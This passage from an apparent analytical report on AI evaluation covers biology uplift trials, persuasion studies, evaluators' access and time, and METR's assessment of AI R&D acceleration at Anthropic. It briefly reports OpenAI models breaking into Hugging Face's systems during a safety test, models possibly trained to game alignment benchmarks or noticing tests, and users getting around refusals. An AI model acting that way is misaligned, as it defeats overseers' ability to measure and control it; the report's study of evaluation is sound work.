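So training is associated with a preference for certain methods, but there is less sign that it changes people's views of which risks matter. It could still affect what gets studied. A team of engineers may agree that chatbots could erode people's skills, then test something else because none of them knows how to run a two-year study of office workers. The survey can't show whether the training or the preference came first, since people who dislike working with human participants may choose technical training for that reason. Supervisors also influence what gets studied. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about improving benchmark scores, described slipping social questions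 into what still looked like an ordinary AI thesis.

### What keeps researchers from studying people

The same survey asked how much various barriers had affected respondents' own research with people. Lack of time was rated highest, averaging 2.6 out of 4, followed by lack of funding (2.3), access to participants (1.8) and lack of collaborators (1.7). Worries about publications and careers, and the work of complying with ethics rules, each averaged about 1. The disciplines did not differ significantly on time, funding or participants. In every discipline, respondents valued research with people more than their own practice reflected.

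Bo and colleagues then interviewed 17 researchers. One had a full proposal for a brain-science experiment on how people work with AI, but lost a major grant and could not raise the estimated $300,000 it needed. Another said a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000 and described a colleague who, after large studies with people, wanted to go back to benchmarks because "you can spend a few months and get a good result". A third had to recruit several times because fraudsters posed as qualified participants. A fourth said fieldwork with partner organisations might take ten times as long for a smaller study. Companies and non-profits often have no ethics board to approve such research, so one non-profit pays for student fellowships at universities instead.

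The researchers recruited most of their respondents through one conference, and over 90% of them lived in North America or Europe. The interviewees were probably more interested in this kind of research than their colleagues. The ranking also records which shortages people feel, which may not be the ones that matter most. In a survey, it is easier to say that you have no time than to admit you would rather do something else. A grant that paid for assistants might also relieve the shortage of time.

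### Four kinds of biological test

Studies with people matter most where a model's knowledge is a poor guide to what its users can do. Biological weapons are the clearest example. Developers and governments want to know whether AI would enable someone to cause an outbreak they could not have caused without it. Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators use substitutes, some of which rely more on assumptions than others.

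The table lists four of them, from the furthest from real use to the closest. Several of the costs it lists come from a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial.

| Test | What it shows | What it takes | What one must assume to infer real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Whether the model knows the answers | $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create two well-known sets, and little to reuse them | A user can get the right answers out of the model, spot its mistakes and act on the advice |
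| Plans marked by experts | Whether people write better plans with AI | Participants, and specialists to write and apply the marking criteria | The plan would work, and its author could carry it out |
| Uplift study on a computer | Whether people solve problems better with AI than with the internet alone | 57 novices, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Lack of knowledge is what holds people back, rather than lack of practical skill |
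| Supervised laboratory trial | Whether people do practical work better with AI | 153 novices for eight weeks, a team of four for over a year, and $1.9 million | Success at set tasks in an equipped laboratory carries over to somebody who has to find the materials, the space and the money |

One of the question sets cost $1 million more than the laboratory trial, so a shortage of money can't fully explain why question sets are so much more common. They are more common mostly because a program can put the same questions to every new model, whereas a trial needs new participants each time. But according to the post, models tend to beat a question set within months, after which it loses much of its value, so the yearly costs are closer than they look. The author thinks the main barrier to more trials is finding people who can organise them.

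### What the cheaper tests suggested

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about why experiments with viruses go wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, more than twice the experts' average.

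Tests in which experts score people's plans have given mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial in which Claude 3 gave 30 experts no significant advantage. In a later trial, reported performance was 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios can mislead, because a group can double its score and still write only plans that would fail.

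Before releasing its Beam model in November 2026, the developer Reflection ran a small trial to test whether Beam would help a novice plan the production of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model, would. Specialists listed 14 things a workable plan should contain. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial does not cover practical skill or access to materials, or show whether any of the plans would work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials, but for more capable models.

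*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) describes the most thorough computer-based study. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds worked through written questions for two months, with AI on some tasks and only the internet on others. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computing task each, with or without AI.

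Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could have. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

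The study's important results come from a small sample, because most of the written results depend on the same ten people. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online. The tasks came from question sets, and some rewarded the skills language models are best at.

### What happened in the laboratory

Earlier laboratory trials had involved only eight or ten people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger one, which Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology, ran between June and August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 adults with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous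 biological questions.

All participants had the same equipment, a safety course, four hours of training in using AI, and 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them the laboratory work. Three of their five tasks together modelled the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
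| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant. AI users did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner, but the difference in success was significant only among people who had attended nearly every session. Because the study tested several tasks and counted participants in two ways, one significant result is weak evidence. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which is a more consistent sign that AI helped.

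Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore lower a novice's chances somewhat or more than double them.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, is:

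*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it. If *p*₁ is 6.6%, doubling the odds makes *p*₂ 12.3%, and *n* is roughly 315 in each group. The trial would have needed about 630 people, four times as many as it had. A small sample does not bias the estimate downward, but a reader who takes "no significant difference" to mean "no effect" will understate the risk.

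Before the result was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). Hong and colleagues cite a forecast of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. According to METR's post, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the result.

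### Why the laboratory result was different

The two intervals do not overlap, since the one for the computer-based study starts at 2.63 and the one for the laboratory study ends at 2.62. The comparison is rough because the first study measured accuracy on questions and the second measured success at practical tasks. But anyone who used the computer-based figure to predict the laboratory result would have greatly overestimated the danger.

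Practical skill explains part of the gap. Watching somebody handle cells can teach things that are hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Novices may also have used the models poorly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, even though a model might have found a problem in one. However, heavier AI users did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

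*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND (2026), suggests that the models themselves were a larger part of the problem. The researchers read the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting the practical work. A model could in principle make this choice correctly from information on a screen.

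In the original trial, 60 people requested materials and 12 finished the task. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41%. The trial had counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested wrong ones too. That count gave a success rate of 21% and made the practical work look like the main obstacle. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because some of the 29 may have been more capable than the others.

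Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If so, the trial's results were correct for the models it tested, but those models have since been replaced, and a new trial might find a larger effect. Active Site has planned another study of novices in 2026, according to the page *Active Site* from MATS, a research training programme, but has not yet published results.

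The analysis also suggests a way to improve the cheaper tests. Specialists write most biology questions in technical language, whereas the trial produced thousands of messages from people who did not know what to ask. Evaluators could give those messages to each new model and have experts check its advice. The tests would still leave out the practical work, but they would no longer depend on the assumption that novices ask good questions.

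None of these trials covers a team of trained biologists who want to make something new. In its post, METR says it expects studies of expert teams to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work would need closer supervision. For now, this case is mostly unmeasured rather than measured through a substitute, although Anthropic and others have tested experts on written plans.

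*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### When a cheap test can rule a risk out

Defenders of question sets can reply that a cheap test only has to identify the models that are safe, not prove that a model is dangerous. If a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help someone cause harm, a year-long laboratory trial is unnecessary. Until recently, according to METR's post, developers could rely on this argument because models scored lower than experts.

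The reasoning is sound if the test covers something an attacker needs and the score is close to the best the model can achieve. Both conditions are hard to meet. A model can help a novice if it is better than a search engine, even if it is worse than an expert, so "worse than experts" is too lenient a standard for passing. Experts can also misjudge what is difficult. Hong and colleagues expected beginners to find growing cells hard, but more than half of those without AI managed it.

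Scores can also understate what an attacker could get from a model. On one set of tasks, Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero. This is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user would get, but a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and some users find ways around refusals. Tools built later may also make the same model more useful.

In the computer-based study, models often did better alone than novices did with their help. A model's own score is therefore more likely to overstate than understate what novices can do with its help, at least until they get better at using AI. A very low score is good evidence that the model would be of little use to a novice, provided the model performed as well as it could and had enough time.

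That argument no longer works for the leading models, because they now outscore experts on most biology question sets. A high score does not establish the risk either, as the laboratory trial showed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This was a sensible response to an inconclusive test, but METR's post notes that safeguards probably took months to build and sometimes block legitimate scientific questions.

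The laboratory trial cannot rule the risk out on its own. For the core tasks, its 95% interval is consistent with AI raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because participants had little practice with AI and newer models have since appeared. METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the question sets seem to show. Between trials, a developer would rely on the cheaper tests. If a trial gave a worrying result, the developer would tighten its safeguards, which it can do only for a model it still controls.

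### Persuasion

Some studies with people can be quick and large. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written text can be as persuasive in experiments as text written by people, and researchers can test this online, with no laboratory and little training for participants. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on 19 models and 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, about 500 times as many as took part in Active Site's trial.

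In one study, training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry, made less difference. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The researchers could separate these effects because they had enough participants to compare many versions of the models.

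A question set could test whether a model will write propaganda when asked, or whether it can answer questions about persuasion techniques, but not whether its writing changes anyone's mind. A cheaper substitute for a study with people is to prompt one model to persuade another that plays a voter. The results would need checking against real people, because a simulated voter may be swayed by arguments that a person would ignore.

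The experiments still require assumptions. Study participants give the model their attention, while a voter can close the window. Changing a survey answer is also easier than changing a vote. Persuasion also differs from harmful manipulation, since an accurate argument can change somebody's mind for good reasons. An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers deceive people about something important for months, so the most worrying cases are the hardest to test. Researchers could learn about some of them from people's existing conversations with chatbots, but chatbot companies hold those records.

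## Access, time and mandate

Evaluators need a company's permission, as well as a budget, to study real conversations with chatbots and much else they would like to examine. Access is what evaluators may see and run, time is how long they have, and mandate is what their funder or the law requires them to examine.

An evaluator can have two of access, time and mandate but lack the third. A university team may have years to work and a free choice of topic, but access only to the finished model. A contractor inside a company may have extensive access but only three days to use it. A government institute may have good access and plenty of time but no mandate to study, say, how chatbots affect children, which is one way a question becomes undone science.

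### What an evaluator may see

Most outsiders get query access, which lets them send text to a model and read its answers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that this is too little for rigorous testing of many safety properties, though it may be enough for others. Testing whether an agent can repair Django takes only queries and a scaffold. Other questions need more:

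| Question | Access it requires | What an evaluator without it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Could a model about to be released help an attacker? | The model before release, without its usual filters | Test the public version later, when refusals may hide what it can do |
| Does the model realise that it is in a test? | Its internal calculations | Look for signs in its answers |
| Did training prepare the model for this particular test? | Training data and history | Write new questions and compare scores |
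| Do people become dependent on a chatbot? | Records of use over many months | Survey users, or simulate them |
| Is AI speeding up a company's own research? | Scores of unreleased models, computing power used in training, interviews with staff | Follow the scores of public models |

In every row the evaluator can still produce some result, so a lack of access often leads to a substitution instead of an omission.

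Training history matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks whose scores companies report. These benchmarks test whether models behave as intended. An outsider who sees only the answers has little chance of telling a well-behaved model from one trained to do well on the test.

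### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that connection limits how much text they can send and receive. They soon reach the limit and can't finish a large evaluation before the release date.

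Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

This testimony comes mostly from unnamed people, and Axios doesn't say how many evaluations were given less time. Testers have a reason to complain because they want more access, but those who depend on a company's goodwill also have a reason to hold back. The testimony is good evidence that some evaluators felt rushed, but not of how common this was.

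A limited connection has the same effect as a shorter testing period. Suppose it allows 1 million tokens a minute, and an evaluator wants to give a model five attempts at each of AISI's 71 short hacking challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt uses its full budget:

days needed = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt / (tokens per minute × 1,440)

This comes to about 12 days, or 49 days if four testers share the connection equally. A tester with a quarter of the connection and five days would have to cut the budget to about 5 million tokens per attempt. The limit in this example is invented, and many real attempts would finish early. But scores on these challenges were still rising at 50 million tokens, so a cut of this size would probably make the score too low.

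Short testing periods also rule out work that more computing power can't speed up. When METR estimates a time horizon, for example, people have to read the suspicious attempts. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes months, so a company that allowed five days for testing before release could use results only from a trial of an earlier model.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is the wrong deadline for testing because a dangerous model could do harm earlier, during training or internal testing. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test, which supports his argument. Testing earlier would ease the shortage of time, but it would require companies to give outsiders deeper access by letting them see unfinished models.

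### Who designs a test and who runs it

Even evaluators with a model and enough time may be carrying out somebody else's plan. Adan and colleagues separate authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure. Whoever has design authority decides which harms, tasks and measures count. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test depends on. The two can belong to different people, which gives four combinations:

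| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence: it can design and run tests, within its budget | Dependent innovation: it can design tests but needs others to run or sustain them |
| **Others design the test** | Execution without design: it runs other people's tests | Extractive collaboration: it supplies data, labour or some of the tasks |

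Adan and colleagues applied this scheme to twelve evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions or users. They classed four as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence.

Only two projects reached what the researchers call high independence, and neither was expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, tested speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A charitable grant paid for the project's 20 or so hours on high-end graphics processors. A group of South African universities analysed the sentiment of tweets in five languages, using its own computers and some paid cloud services.

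In a study led from Barcelona, by contrast, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans of 120 patients, and researchers in Spain did all the design and analysis. The computing ran on one ordinary graphics card, so a shortage of hardware can't explain why the African hospitals did none of this work. Adan and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the specialist expertise, institutional support and authority.

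The Uhura benchmark falls between these cases. Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English tests into six African languages and ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits, and several co-authors worked at OpenAI. The team could publish its results, but either company could have ended the team's access. None of the twelve projects recorded access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a company's private one, so their evidence came too late to affect a decision about release.

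Among the projects studied, design authority alone never gave more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the definition, because the researchers acknowledge that they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their sample also includes only projects with enough public documentation. The more useful finding is that the projects need different remedies. Sunbird needs another grant, whereas Uhura's team needs access that a company can't withdraw.

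### Kenya's part in the joint exercises

If these arrangements existed only because African institutions lack resources, they should disappear in a group of mostly rich countries. To check, Adan and colleagues recorded what each of ten government institutes did in three joint tests. The international network of AI safety institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran a pilot in November 2024, a test covering ten languages and hacking in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025.

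Kenya, the network's only African member, took part in the second and third exercises. In the language exercise, its staff marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the marking guide and led the analysis. Anyone can download the two models tested in that exercise, so developers could not have kept Kenya from running them by refusing access.

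Kenya contributed more to the exercise on agents, writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other institute outside the leadership contributed new tasks. Singapore again ran the tests and supplied the scoring method. The reports do not mention Kenya running any tests itself or having the right to repeat the exercise on later models.

Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs either. It did the translation, marking and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office all ran at least one set of tests without leading an exercise. National income alone therefore doesn't explain how the work was divided. It is also unclear from the documents whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role, since sharing work is an ordinary reason to cooperate.

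Kenya closed part of a gap by contributing fraud tasks that the exercise would otherwise have lacked. Control over the scoring could have closed more of it. In the agent exercise, automatic scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best able to notice Kiswahili mistakes had little say over the scorer. The records don't show that this caused the mistakes, and Singapore might have found the scorer just as hard to fix.

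Having no right to repeat the test may matter more in the long run. Developers replace models within months, and a country that can't rerun its own fraud tasks has to wait for the next joint exercise to learn whether a new model is safer. Adan and colleagues had found no later published exercise by October 2026.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had far more control when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The question mattered because Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by the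 time it reaches that threshold.

According to METR passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, figures on computing power, staff numbers and internal surveys. They held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the speed-up spent a lot of time collecting data for them. But the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld some relevant information.

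The work needed little labour from METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which works out to a little over half a year of one person's time for the assessment. At METR's base pay for technical staff, that time costs about $105,000 to $180,000. METR took no payment from Anthropic but did receive free tokens. Many universities could fund that much work but could not have bought the data it used.

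METR had previously examined the same question with less access. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February. The review used evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this level of access can check whether a company's argument is coherent, but has to take most of the underlying figures on trust.

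### What the deeper access made measurable

METR could now do its own analysis. It found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The scores of unreleased models contributed less to this estimate than one might expect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

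Inside access helped more with identifying the cause of the speed-up. METR could check how fast Anthropic's training had been growing, and it is confident that a faster increase in computing power does not explain the change. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI, but considers this figure very uncertain. Staff polls on Slack suggested that the newest internal model made people about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because employees had answered quickly and a person who writes code faster doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company.

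METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

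The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the warning threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed that threshold.

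### What the redactions kept from readers

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might slow progress over the next year. METR says it saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck but isn't confident about this. Readers can't examine its reasons.

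The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which tends to produce a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, the index suggests progress is 1.4 times as fast, rather than 1.9. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the argument that Anthropic left in. Shlegeris may be right, but readers cannot check whether the evidence Anthropic removed answers Ord's objection.

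Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would worsen the risk by showing other developers how to go faster.

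That is a serious reason for keeping some details secret, but the company that decided what to hide also benefited from hiding it. Cotra's argument suggests that METR's word can't fully replace the evidence, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A reader therefore can't assume that another competent evaluator would have reached the same conclusion from the same data. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and its team disagreed about how to interpret some of the evidence.

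Even if the full version, which ran to about 100 pages, is not published, a regulator or a second evaluator could read it and report whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should demand to see it.

Deeper access may lead to more redaction, because the most informative data is often also the most sensitive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier one-month pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Two assessments on different subjects are too few to establish a pattern.

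Anthropic has since changed its terms. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly. The six employees still cannot access customer data or model architecture, so they could not use people's chat records to study dependence on chatbots.

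Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which has started at that level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. A reviewer assigned one chapter has no mandate to check whether the report omits another risk entirely.

### What standards and rules require

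AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations by third parties. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report*. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the standard requires:

- open-ended query access at the least, and ideally access to the model's internals
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
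- enough time for a thorough assessment
- freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results
- openness about the methods used

The shared connections that testers described to Axios might meet the first condition but fail the second and third. METR's assessment at Anthropic easily meets the first. It may not meet the fourth, because METR could state its conclusions freely but could not present most of its best evidence for them.

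None of the eight African projects in which an African evaluator tested models documents all the conditions. Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would document them all, and that organisations that already had good infrastructure did most of the drafting. A standard can be demanding for good reasons, but if developers give access only to evaluators who already meet it, poorer groups will find it harder to get the access they need to qualify.

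The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice expects developers that sign it to give their evaluation teams adequate staff, computing power, time and access to the model. It also expects them to bring in qualified independent evaluators in most cases, though not, for example, when a company has searched and found none. These provisions cover the main shortages that testers complain about, but signing is voluntary, and the AI Office has to judge what counts as "adequate". The office's pay makes it hard to hire people who know how long a thorough test takes.

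Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But companies still choose the evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. Chan's remark about staying on a company's good side would remain true as long as the company can choose a different evaluator next time.

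### When the mandate changes

A government institute depends less on developers' goodwill for its funding, but politicians can change its mandate. In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, as well as the effectiveness of safeguards on Anthropic's model.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new role that emphasised national security and competition with foreign AI. The following month, the White House used its AI Action Plan to ask the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. In September, the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The evaluation tested whether the models repeated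 Communist Party narratives, as well as their security and general ability.

The new mandate probably led to the new subject, given the timing and how closely the test matches the instruction. DeepSeek had become famous in January 2025, so the institute might have tested its models anyway, but it would have had less reason to measure their politics. The centre also kept testing hacking, so the new topic did not replace all the old ones.

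A name change alone is much weaker evidence that testing has changed. The international network dropped "safety" from its title in late 2025, but that doesn't show that any member changed its tests. The United States' absence from the July 2025 joint exercise doesn't show this either, because the published records don't explain it.

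## How far resources explain the gaps, and when selection is justified

The US institute began testing Chinese models for propaganda after the White House asked it to, and it could have done so without any change in its budget or staff. Instructions, interests and law can all affect what evaluators test, so it takes an argument to show that resources do too. The argument has three premises:

1. What evaluators test differs from what matters to decisions.
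2. The difference follows cost and feasibility, so evaluators test more of what is cheap and practical.
3. When resources change, what evaluators test changes too.

If all three are true, resources affect which things evaluators measure as well as how much measuring they do.

### How strong each premise is

The surveys support the first premise, especially the finding by Yu and colleagues that four in five safety benchmarks cover only known risks. The main objection is that someone has to decide what matters, and often the critics do. Environmental science offers a cleaner case because a regulator set the priorities. In 2006, the US Environmental Protection Agency named 13 widely produced chemicals as high priorities for research because so little was known about them. Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, counted how often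 articles in 78 journals dealt with particular chemicals between 2000 and 2009. They found 9,573 links to copper and 352 to all 13 priority chemicals combined, five of which did not appear at all.

The same study supports the second premise. The ten most studied substances were all metals or similar elements, which laboratories can measure with a common, inexpensive instrument. But people are still exposed to these substances, so some of the attention may be justified.

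In AI, the clearest support comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most serious risks. OpenAI says it now releases models more often and therefore needs "scalable" evaluations, which are automated tests it can run on every important release. It does slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, only when its safety advisers want more evidence. A shortage of time thus helps determine which kind of test is routine.

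Tests that need few resources may be common for other reasons too, as coding tests may be because customers buy coding tools. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders examine American models most, followed by Chinese ones, and attribute this mainly to the models' popularity.

Studies in other sciences, such as those of engineered mice and satellite images, support the third premise well, but nobody seems to have run an equivalent study on AI evaluators. The experiments with token budgets show that more money can raise a score that was too low, but not that it would lead an evaluator to choose a different risk to measure.

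### What the rival explanations predict

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Shortage of resources | Cheap tests are common, costly ones are rare, and richer evaluators cover more. |
| Commercial and reputational interests | Developers drop cheap tests that could embarrass them and pay for costly ones that protect the business. |
| Legal demands | Testing changes when a rule takes effect, mainly among the companies it binds. |
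| Judgements about gravity | The worst risks get tests, whatever the cost. |
| Vague concepts | Even rich evaluators leave a gap until somebody produces a workable definition. |

Several of these can be true at once. For example, a company's bias team may be understaffed because the company prefers to spend money on something that sells. The team would truthfully blame a lack of resources, but the company's interests would have caused the shortage.

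### Cheap reporting that stopped

Resource constraints alone can't easily explain the fall in environmental reporting. Developers know what hardware they used and for how long, and they can estimate the emissions with existing software. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined 754 notable models released from 2010 to early 2025. The share whose developers published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell sharply, even though measurement methods were improving. By May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

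Differences between developers are also evidence against a shortage of resources as the explanation for the gaps. On the 0-to-3 scale that Reuel and colleagues used, Meta averaged 2.75 for environmental reporting, OpenAI 0.29 and Anthropic 0. The non-profit Ai2, with far less money than any of them, averaged 1.5. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) names only IBM and Writer as disclosing the computing power, energy and water used in the final training run. Writer is much smaller than OpenAI or Google.

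Companies' interests explain this pattern better, but it is less clear which ones. One developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues thought companies wanted to avoid looking bad. Luccioni and colleagues connect the fall with the more commercial and secretive market that followed ChatGPT, in which developers stopped revealing even the size of their models. A company might therefore withhold energy figures to protect its methods as well as its reputation.

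Neither motive fits the many small developers who share models on Hugging Face. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million models there include any information about their environmental footprint. Most of the people who upload them probably have little reputation at stake, and nobody expects the figures from them. Outsiders can fill part of this gap. The study's estimates of training emissions came within a factor of two of the disclosed figure for about 74% of the 292 models it checked. Developers of the most widely used commercial models disclose much less information that outsiders could use for such estimates.

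### A costly trial that went ahead

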